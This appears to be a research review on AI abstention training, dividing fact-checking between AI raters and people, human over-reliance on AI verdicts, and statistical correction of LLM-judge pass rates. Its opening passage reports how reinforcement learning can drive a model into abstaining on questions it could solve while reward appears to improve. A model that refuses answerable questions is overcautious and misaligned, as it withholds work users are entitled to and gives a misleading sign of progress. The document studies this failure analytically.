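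Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model can get stuck abstaining. If it answers a question with probability a, the training signal for answering more or less often is proportional to a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when a is 0.5 and about 0.01 when a is 0.01. The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting away from the original model, contains the same factor, so it is also weak when the model rarely answers, which is when it is needed. The average reward still rises toward zero as wrong answers disappear, so the training curve looks like progress.

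The proof requires that answering everything loses points on average and that all questions share a limited internal signal for whether to answer. In the experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model collapsed within ten steps on questions it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model later escaped the collapse in its only run.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also erase the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose the penalty is 4.5 and a group contains seven abstentions and one answer. After the division, the answer scores +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, the same as with a penalty of 1. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, although the developer set the penalty so that it would answer only when more than 82% sure. To fix this, Che and colleagues propose a method close to RLCR. They make the model answer every question, score its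 confidence with the Brier rule, and apply a cutoff only after training.

The same division may help explain a result from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. They trained models with rewards of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and −0.5, 0 or 0.5 for abstaining. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three datasets, coverage varied by no more than five percentage points across the three abstention rewards. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the division turns any advantage for abstaining into a full-sized one, so the exact reward hardly matters.

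A fixed reward also commits the developer to one level of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that adapting to a setting where errors matter more or less generally means retraining the model or choosing another one. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by training for accuracy alone and withholding low-confidence answers afterwards. When they used a probe to measure confidence, the error rate was on average 1.5 points lower than for TruthRL, a method that trains models to abstain, at the same coverage. The gain came from one of the three models, Qwen3 8B, where the error rate was 5 points lower. The methods were about equal on the two older models.

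In a different comparison, Mohamadi and colleagues found that training models to abstain worked better. Whenever errors carried a penalty, their models scored higher than an RLCR-style model with a confidence cutoff, but the researchers had trained a separate model for each penalty. A single model trained with the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to changes in the penalty and did worse than the separate models.

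## Fact-checking divided between an AI rater and people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people judge the cases in which an AI grader had low confidence. The Google DeepMind study used 1,918 sentences that the company's chatbot, Gemini, wrote for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The graders decided whether each sentence was accurate, and the study treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the correct answer.

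### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict of the remaining outputs, which averaged about 33 per sentence. Its confidence was the share of those outputs that agreed with the majority. Estimating confidence by repeated sampling did badly in one of the exam-grading studies because the runs nearly always agreed. Here the confidence scores tracked accuracy fairly well, perhaps because each run searched the web afresh.

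The human raters were 475 people with no special training in fact-checking, recruited through Prolific, a site for finding research participants. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of about five raters per sentence was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%), still below the AI's 87.7%.

The AI's lead disappeared on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or less. The published figures imply the middle column:

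| | Confidence above 0.62 (1,638 sentences) | Confidence of 0.62 or less (280) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 92.4% | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Majority of human raters | 82.2% | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI above the cutoff, people below it | 92.4% | 71.3% | 89.3% |

The combination corrected about 30 more sentences than the AI alone, with people rating only 15% of the material. Over half of the AI's errors were on sentences it rated with high confidence, so even perfect human raters would have raised the total only to 93.5%.

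### A cutoff chosen on the same sentences

Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it was among the cutoffs with the highest combined accuracy on these 1,918 sentences. Choosing and testing a cutoff on the same data tends to overstate the gain. The combination beat the AI over a range of cutoffs below 0.74, so the result does not depend on one particular value. However, the study does not show that 0.62 would work on new sentences. A developer could set the cutoff on separate labelled items, as in the cascades of AI judges. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a similar method that uses expert evaluations to decide which AI answers to release, while controlling the error rate among those released.

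A follow-up that Jain directed did use separate data, and the gain nearly vanished. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) set cutoffs on 40% of their items and tested them on the other 952. The items came from eight datasets covering knowledge, factuality, long documents and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9%, the majority vote of human raters on 49.9%, and the best combination of the two on 69.3%, a net gain of four items over GPT-5-mini alone.

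The main obstacle was finding the items on which people could help. The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of items, so perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy. But the AI's confidence did little to identify these items, and on the deception tasks its AUROC was about 0.5, which is chance level. The dataset most like DeepMind's consisted of questions that people could answer by searching the web. Accuracy on it rose from 86.7% to 88.3%, which matches the original gain of 1.6 points but amounts to three questions out of 180.

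### Ten ways to show the AI's work

Jain and colleagues next varied what people saw when they rated the doubtful sentences. They divided the raters into ten separate groups of about 72:

- One group worked unaided.
- One saw the AI's search queries and results.
- One also saw the evidence, meaning the quotes the AI had selected, with links to their sources.
- Six saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence.
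- One saw a "debate", in which one AI output argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

These are the accuracies of individual raters on the 280 sentences for three of the groups. The other figures imply the 45%.

| Shown to raters | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
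| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

Evidence without a verdict was the only format that significantly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made raters more likely to accept its errors. Debate and search results alone made no significant difference.

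The overall result for evidence (p = 0.023) is weaker than it looks because the researchers compared nine formats with the unaided group. If no format had any effect, nine independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 19% of the time.

The best format also depends on how accurate the AI is on the items that people receive. If the effects in the table stayed the same on other sentences, showing the verdict and reasoning would beat showing evidence alone only where the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the AI alone would do better than raters given either kind of help. So if a pipeline sends people only the items they grade better than the AI does, it would almost never have a reason to show them the AI's verdict.

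### Whether confidence itself misleads reviewers

Raters did significantly worse on the AI's errors when they saw its verdict with either its confidence or its reasoning, but not significantly worse when they saw the verdict alone. This is weak evidence that the confidence score caused the harm. Among raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict, the estimated harm was slightly smaller for those who also saw the confidence score.

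In another fact-checking experiment, disclosing the AI's confidence did no harm. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, showed people a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o that a statement was true. Their best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to people along with the probability. Accuracy was statistically indistinguishable when the probability was hidden on those remaining cases.

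The two results are compatible. A probability near 0.5 gives people little to follow because it hardly favors either answer, whereas a verdict of "Accurate" with a written argument favors one even if it is labeled low-confidence.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that people made too little use of the AI's confident predictions, mostly because they overestimated the quality of their own information. Routing by confidence avoids this problem because nobody reviews the confident verdicts. People can also trust an AI too much when it is not confident, and hiding its verdict on doubtful items reduces that problem.

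### Measuring over-reliance

Jain and colleagues count over-reliance only when assisted raters do worse than unaided ones on the sentences the AI got wrong, because people also make mistakes without advice. Unaided raters were wrong on 38.5% of these sentences and raters who saw only evidence were wrong on 36%, so evidence caused no over-reliance by this measure. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict together did about 16 percentage points worse than unaided raters. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, instead defines over-reliance as how often people accept wrong advice.

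Under-reliance is how often raters are wrong when the AI is right. This measure has no such correction, so even the raters who made the best use of the AI's correct verdicts had an under-reliance of 14%.

Comparing groups cannot identify which individuals the AI misled. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question-answering teams, counts how often people abandon a correct initial answer for the AI's wrong one. This happened in 1.7% of the cases where people were initially right, but in more than 10% when several AIs agreed on the same wrong answer. Asking for an answer first gives a more direct measure, but earlier research found that committing to an answer before seeing advice can reduce over-reliance, so the method may change the behavior it measures.

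Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were still much less accurate than unaided raters on the cases the AI got wrong.

### When the raters had more practice

The comparison of ten formats had too few ratings per sentence for majority votes, so Jain and colleagues ran the evidence format again with 264 people. The participants' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. But the researchers had let people from earlier rounds take part again, so the gain over the original 89.3% mixes the effects of evidence and practice.

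A later wave ran unaided and assisted versions at the same time, with the same pool of people:

| Shown to raters | Combined accuracy, earlier rounds | Combined accuracy, later wave |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | not tested | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | not tested | 88.9% |

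Unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Every combination of raters and AI still beat the AI alone, so dividing the work gave a more consistent benefit than assisting the raters.

With practice, raters may have learned to find good evidence themselves. They may also have taken more care. The average pace fell from 25 ratings an hour in the first round to 13 in the later wave, though three of the four later groups also had AI output to read. Some raters had probably also seen some of the sentences before.

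For a developer with experienced reviewers, the more relevant comparison is 90.3% against 90.5%, which gives little reason to build an assistant. The six-point gain in the ten-group experiment suggests that novices may benefit more. A developer could also use fewer reviewers, because the later wave reached 89.7% with individual unaided ratings instead of majority votes.

### Raters who could not decide

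The AI's uncertainty about a sentence determined whether people graded it, but those people were expected to reach a definite verdict. Although they could choose "can't confidently assess" or skip a sentence, the instructions asked them to avoid both. The researchers scored "can't confidently assess" as wrong and converted "unsupported", "disputed" and tied votes to "inaccurate".

This scoring makes people look less accurate than they would if they guessed. Jain and colleagues do not report how often raters chose the option, but suppose they did so on 10% of the doubtful sentences. The unaided raters, who scored 67.3%, would then have been right on about 75% of the sentences they answered. If they had guessed on the rest and been right half the time, they would have scored 72.3%. The AI always gave a verdict, so the scoring did not lower its accuracy. People beat the AI on these sentences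 despite this disadvantage, which makes the finding more convincing.

This scoring makes the comparison between formats harder to interpret. If evidence had cut the share of sentences that raters declined to judge from 10% to 4%, and raters had guessed on the extra 6%, accuracy would have risen by three points, half of the measured gain, without anyone judging better. The scoring also affects the measure of over-reliance, because a rater who declines to judge a sentence that the AI got wrong counts the same as one who accepts the AI's error.

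When the AI rater answers "can't confidently assess," a working pipeline could send the sentence to a trained fact-checker, like those who supplied the reference labels. Scoring that answer as wrong assumes no fact-checker is available.

The raters also stated their confidence on a four-point scale, which the analysis didn't use. Using it might not have helped much. When Xu, Dahmani and colleagues sent items to people only if the AI was unsure and the people were confident, accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 69.2% when they used the AI's confidence alone.

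### Telling people that the AI deferred

None of the ten formats simply told raters that the AI had been unsure and left the decision to them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested that message with 198 people, who looked for animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The AI had deferred on all 80 photographs, but each person learned this for only half of them. For half, they also saw the AI's prediction. The published averages imply the two approximate figures:

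| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | About 56% |
| Told that the AI deferred | 61.9% | About 59% |

Telling people about the deferral helped, possibly because they expected a hard photograph and concentrated more. Showing them the AI's prediction hurt overall, since it raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI was right but lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. People already tended to agree with the AI's correct predictions, so its wrong ones could change more of their answers.

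The researchers chose photographs on which the AI was right exactly half the time, which made its predictions unusually unhelpful. Its accuracy on all the photographs it deferred was 57.7%. At that rate, the same effects would lower human accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of 1.8.

People followed the AI more when they were unsure. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar pattern in 206 cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. Routing doubtful items to people therefore risks showing them the AI's verdict when they are most likely to follow it and it is least likely to be right.

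A deferral message can also mislead. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, had 259 clinicians decide on treatments for patients with breathing failure, which can have up to three causes at once. The AI could give predictions for some causes and defer on others. On the causes where its predictions were mostly wrong, the results were:

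| | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions replaced by a message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

When the predictions were withheld, clinicians no longer gave the unneeded treatments those predictions had caused, but they still missed needed ones. They may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, or they may have paid more attention to the causes for which the AI did give a prediction. The photograph task had no equivalent, because the AI deferred on the whole question. Bondi and colleagues doubted that their exact results would carry over to other tasks.

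### When a team beats both of its members

DeepMind's result looks like an exception to the wider evidence. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, teams beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.23. Teams beat the better one by 0.46 when that was the people, but did worse than it by 0.54 when it was the AI.

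For example, in one of the experiments, people were right about fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

The 2024 analysis mostly covers older AI systems, but a new one by the same researchers reaches a similar result for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53 and worse than their better member alone by 0.35, although only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects could be used for the second comparison.

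DeepMind's AI was better than people overall, so these averages would lead us to expect a loss from combining them. DeepMind's study avoided a loss by letting the AI decide most sentences alone and giving people only those on which they were better. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. When people in DeepMind's study worked this way, rating every sentence with AI help, they did not beat the AI. *AutoAnalysis* also finds better results where people and AI divided the work, but this is a correlation across different experiments.

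The 2024 analysis found that showing confidence or explanations did not significantly change team performance. DeepMind's ten-group experiment had similar results. The formats with reasoning, verdicts or confidence did not significantly change overall accuracy, because their benefits when the AI was right offset the harm when it was wrong.

Like DeepMind's results, Bondi and colleagues' support hiding an uncertain verdict, but they fit the pooled evidence less well. Their participants were more accurate than the AI on the deferred photographs (58.4% to 50%), so the average pattern would predict a gain from showing them its predictions, but accuracy fell. People were near chance on the photographs the AI got wrong, so they had little basis for rejecting its errors. To benefit from an AI's verdict, even people who are more accurate on average need to be able to tell when it is wrong.

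If people's mistakes in using AI predictions cannot be corrected, it is better to give each item to either a person or an AI grader. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues reached that conclusion from an experiment with data from Stanford University Hospital, finding that cases should rarely go to people with AI help.

The share of statements worth sending to people shrinks as the AI improves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, in their fact-checking task. The best policy would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though much smaller than with GPT-4o, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

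## Estimating an overall figure from uncertain AI labels

Many pipelines report only an overall figure, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that are accurate. Estimating that figure doesn't require a verdict on every reply, so the pipeline can leave doubtful replies unresolved and express the doubt as an interval around the figure. The interval has to allow for the AI judge's mistakes, but *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most pipelines either treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections.

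### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 70% of a chatbot's answers. On answers that people have labelled, it passes 90% of the good ones (its sensitivity) and fails 70% of the bad ones (its specificity). If a share θ of the chatbot's answers are good, the judge should pass 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) of them. Setting this equal to 0.70 and solving for θ gives

θ = (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.60, or about 67%.

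Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. The raw figure is only three points off here because this judge's errors happen to cancel out when 75% of answers are good. The same judge would pass 42% of the answers from a chatbot that is right 20% of the time. Grading more answers only narrows the interval around the wrong number. When Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates, 95% intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except when the true rate was one of a few values. Corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

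With 1,000 graded answers, plus 100 good and 100 bad answers labelled by people, the corrected interval runs from about 57% to 77%, compared with 67% to 73% for the raw rate. The developer could have got a narrower interval without the judge by having people label 200 randomly chosen answers. If 67% of those were good, the interval would run from about 60% to 73%.

Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where the human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate than correcting the labels from any of the seven judges they tested. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the judges that came closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to be worth using.

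### Measuring the judge's bias directly

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. People label a random sample of the chatbot's answers, and the developer computes

estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample.

If the judge passes 70% of all answers, and its pass rate on the sample is three percentage points higher than people's, the estimate is 67%. Power tuning refines this method by giving the judge's labels the weight between 0 and 1 that makes the estimate as precise as possible. A useless judge gets a weight near 0, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

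The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's labels and people's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends this formula for planning:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human labels and N the number of answers. For the judge in the example, ρ² is 0.38, so 200 human labels among 1,000 answers give about the same precision as 288 human labels without the judge. The margin of error is about 5.4 points, compared with 6.5 for the 200 human labels alone and nearly 10 for the Rogan-Gladen correction.

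### Letting confidence choose what people label

In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) use a language model's confidence to decide which texts people label. The model labels every text and then states the probability that its label is right. As people label some of the texts, a second, small model learns to predict the language model's squared error from its stated confidence. The probability π that a person labels each remaining text is proportional to the square root of the squared error predicted for it.

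Sampling this way over-represents texts on which the model is unsure, so the estimate has to reweight them:

estimate = average over all texts of λĤ + (H − λĤ) × ξ/π

Each text's term in the estimate is λĤ + (H − λĤ)ξ/π, where Ĥ is the model's label, H is the human label, λ is the power-tuning weight, π is the text's chance of being selected for human labelling, and ξ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not. If a text has a 10% chance of selection, its correction H − λĤ is multiplied by ten when it is selected and by zero when it is not, so ξ/π averages 1. The term therefore averages λĤ + H − λĤ, which is H, however bad the model's label is.

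Suppose a judge passes 700 of 1,000 answers, and the developer can afford 140 human labels:

| | Judge confident | Judge doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 800 | 200 |
| Predicted error rate | 4% | 36% |
| Chance of a human label | 10% | 30% |
| Human labels | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong passes minus wrong fails | 3 | 9 |
| Answers each label represents | 10 | 3.3 |
| Correction to the number passed | −30 | −30 |

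With the judge's labels at full weight, the estimate is 640 out of 1,000, or 64%. Without the reweighting, the developer would subtract 12/140 from the pass rate and report about 61%.

Confidence affects only the chance of selection, which the developer sets and therefore knows. A misleading confidence score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. These are the margins of error for the example if the error rates in the table are correct:

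| Use of the 140 labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only, chosen at random | 8.0 points |
| Judge plus labels chosen at random | 5.8 points |
| Judge plus labels chosen by confidence | 5.1 points |
| Same, but with the two selection chances in a 3 to 1 ratio the wrong way round | 8.0 points |

In the last row, people mostly check answers the judge got right. The interval is still valid, but the judge has saved no labels.

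The guarantee holds for large samples and requires that every text have some chance of selection and that people label every text selected. If reviewers skip the hardest ones, the weights are wrong. Gligorić and colleagues also warn that the texts must represent the population of interest. The interval covers the figure people would get if they labelled every text, including any effect of forcing raters to choose on ambiguous items.

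### Politeness, global warming and political bias

Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on three existing sets of human labels: 5,480 online requests rated for politeness, 2,300 headlines about global warming and 2,000 news articles rated for political leaning. They estimated five quantities, with intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The gains in the table are increases in the effective number of human labels, starting from 500:

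| Quantity | Gain, labels chosen by confidence | Gain, labels chosen at random | Coverage, chosen by confidence | Coverage, GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 95% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and similar words on politeness | 319% | −8% | 94% | 69% |
| Link between words like "proven" and agreeing that warming is serious | 103% | 14% | 96% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 97% | 2% |
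| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 91% | 90% |

Coverage here is how often the interval contained the value computed from all the human labels. The method needed about 250 to 750 human labels to match the precision of 1,000, depending on the quantity being estimated.

GPT-4o's labels agreed with people's most closely on the headlines (Cohen's κ = 0.57). But using its labels alone reversed the direction of the link with words like "proven", and none of the intervals contained the correct value. Agreement across all the headlines does not rule out more frequent errors on headlines containing those words.

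Confidence probably explains only part of the gains. For the two politeness estimates, the selection rule also favored texts that had more effect on the estimate, which may account for much of the 319%. The comparison with random labelling is also uneven, because the random method always gave GPT-4o's labels full weight. Power tuning would have reduced or removed that method's losses. In the last two rows, which are the closest to a pass rate, using confidence to choose which texts to label added only nine and three percentage points to the gain.

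A test with degraded confidence scores supports the same conclusion. The researchers added random noise to the scores for the global-warming headlines until the scores barely distinguished right labels from wrong ones. Coverage stayed at 93% or more with 500 labels, and the gain fell only from 43% to 41%. This is good evidence that the method tolerates poor confidence scores, but it also suggests that the scores were contributing little.

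Power tuning protects against bad labels from the model, but not against a bad choice of texts for people to label. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) gives a survey example in which sampling based on poorly estimated uncertainty produced less precise results than choosing people at random. The paper's remedy is to mix the confidence-based selection chances with equal ones, relying less on confidence when it predicts errors badly. A developer who has not yet tested a judge's confidence could start with equal chances and shift towards items the judge is unsure about as the human labels come in.

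### When abstentions leave the denominator

Abstentions can bias an overall figure even if the judge's selective risk is zero, meaning it makes no mistakes on the answers it grades. Suppose it abstains on 20 of 100 answers, and that 64 of the 80 it grades are good, as are 6 of the 20 it doesn't. Dropping the abstentions gives 64 / 80, or 80%, when the true figure is 70%. The error equals the share of abstentions times the difference between the proportions of graded and ungraded answers that are good, which is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.1.

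This can also reverse a comparison. Suppose the judge can grade every answer from a second chatbot, and 75% of them are good. That chatbot would score five points below the first, although it is five points better. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) raises this concern about judges that abstain when their confidence is low.

A low overall abstention rate can hide a high rate on part of the material. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, JEV abstained on 28 of 3,414 items, but 27 of those fell under three grading criteria. On one set of dialogues, its accuracy was calculated from 208 items, while a version without an abstain option was scored on all 225. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges of answers about images, two judges abstained on nearly half the items in one category when the prompt allowed "N/A". The benchmark excludes those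 items from the scores but reports the abstention rate beside them, so readers can at least see what share of the items is missing.

Scores that are missing for reasons other than abstention can have the same effect. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) used several AI judges to grade a dental hygiene coach on seven measures. One judge failed to return 0.6% of its scores, and running it again produced the same gaps. Keeping only the responses it scored on all seven measures would discard 4.4% of the responses.

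Developers who test for bias often remove the chatbot's refusals before grading. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that if a chatbot refuses one group more often than another, no judge can detect this in the remaining answers.

Without any human labels, the developer in the example can report a range. If all 20 ungraded answers were bad, the figure would be 64%, and if all were good, it would be 84%. Having people label ten randomly chosen answers from the 20 would narrow this range considerably. If three of the ten were good, the estimate would be (64 + 6) / 100, or 70%. In the confidence-driven method, an abstention can count as very low confidence, which gives the item a high chance of human labelling. The graded items still need some human labels, since real judges make mistakes on those too.

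*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) also treats abstentions as missing data, but it estimates how well the classifier would have scored if it had never abstained. That is useful for comparing judges, but when estimating a chatbot's pass rate, the missing data is whether the ungraded answers were good.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that when the answers humans label are chosen at random, a judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), even if it grades unlimited answers. Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. If the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the answers of the model it grades, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels.

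A model that is right on 90 of 100 answers shows why. A judge that also makes ten mistakes has as many errors of its own as there are errors to find. Here are three such judges, each with 90% accuracy:

| Judge | Raw pass rate | ρ² | Labels that do the work of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 100% | 0 | 1,000 |
| Fails 5 right answers, passes 5 wrong ones | 90% | 0.20 | 802 |
| Fails 10 right answers, passes no wrong ones | 80% | 0.44 | 556 |

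Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many labels a judge saves. Even the raw pass rate can mislead. The middle judge's rate is exactly right, but the overly strict judge is more useful once the developer corrects for its strictness.

In experiments on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, the gain from using GPT-4 as a judge never reached two. Those models are old, but the theorem applies to any judge that is no better than the model it grades.

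When Dorner and colleagues replaced the verdicts of the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, with the probability it gave to each answer, they saved more labels for every model they tested. The gain slightly exceeded a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, which was about five percentage points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. They prove a similar limit for graded scores, though only for prediction-powered inference.

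The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle multiply the effective number of labels by four. The theorem also doesn't apply when confidence is used to choose which items to label, which is how Gligorić and colleagues could report a gain of 319%, a factor of about 4.2.

### Reporting a figure with its interval

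Guidelines proposed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ask evaluators for intervals and for some treatment of judge errors. Arawjo argues that such calls often leave out the method, and supplies one:

- Tune the judge on different items from those used to correct it.
- Choose the items for human labelling at random, with at least 30 per system or condition.
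- Check ρ². At 0.4, the judge adds roughly half again to the effective number of labels, and below 0.2 it is not worth using.
- Apply the correction however good the agreement looks.
- Report the judge's exact version and prompt, how people labelled the items, ρ², the correction and the effective number of labels.

The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, tests on raw judge scores produced false differences between systems most often when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because, as a judge's random errors shrink, agreement rises and any remaining bias towards one system becomes easier to mistake for a real difference.

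Comparing models raises a further problem, because developers may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction allows this if only the mix of good and bad answers changes, whereas ordinary prediction-powered inference becomes biased. But reuse still relies on the constancy that Vossler and colleagues assumed, with the same error rates for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points, were:

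| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered, with power tuning | −0.9 | 14.9 |

Reusing the error rates made both comparisons worse than no correction. In biology, the 95% interval ran from −49 to −19, all of it favoring the wrong model. Using separate error rates avoided that mistake, but the interval of −64 to 53 was too wide to show which model was better. Prediction-powered inference identified the better model, but its interval of 6 to 24 did not include the true lead.

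Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) for each model, with an interval. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and the interval for Gemma included zero. When J is that low or differs that much between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favorable result.
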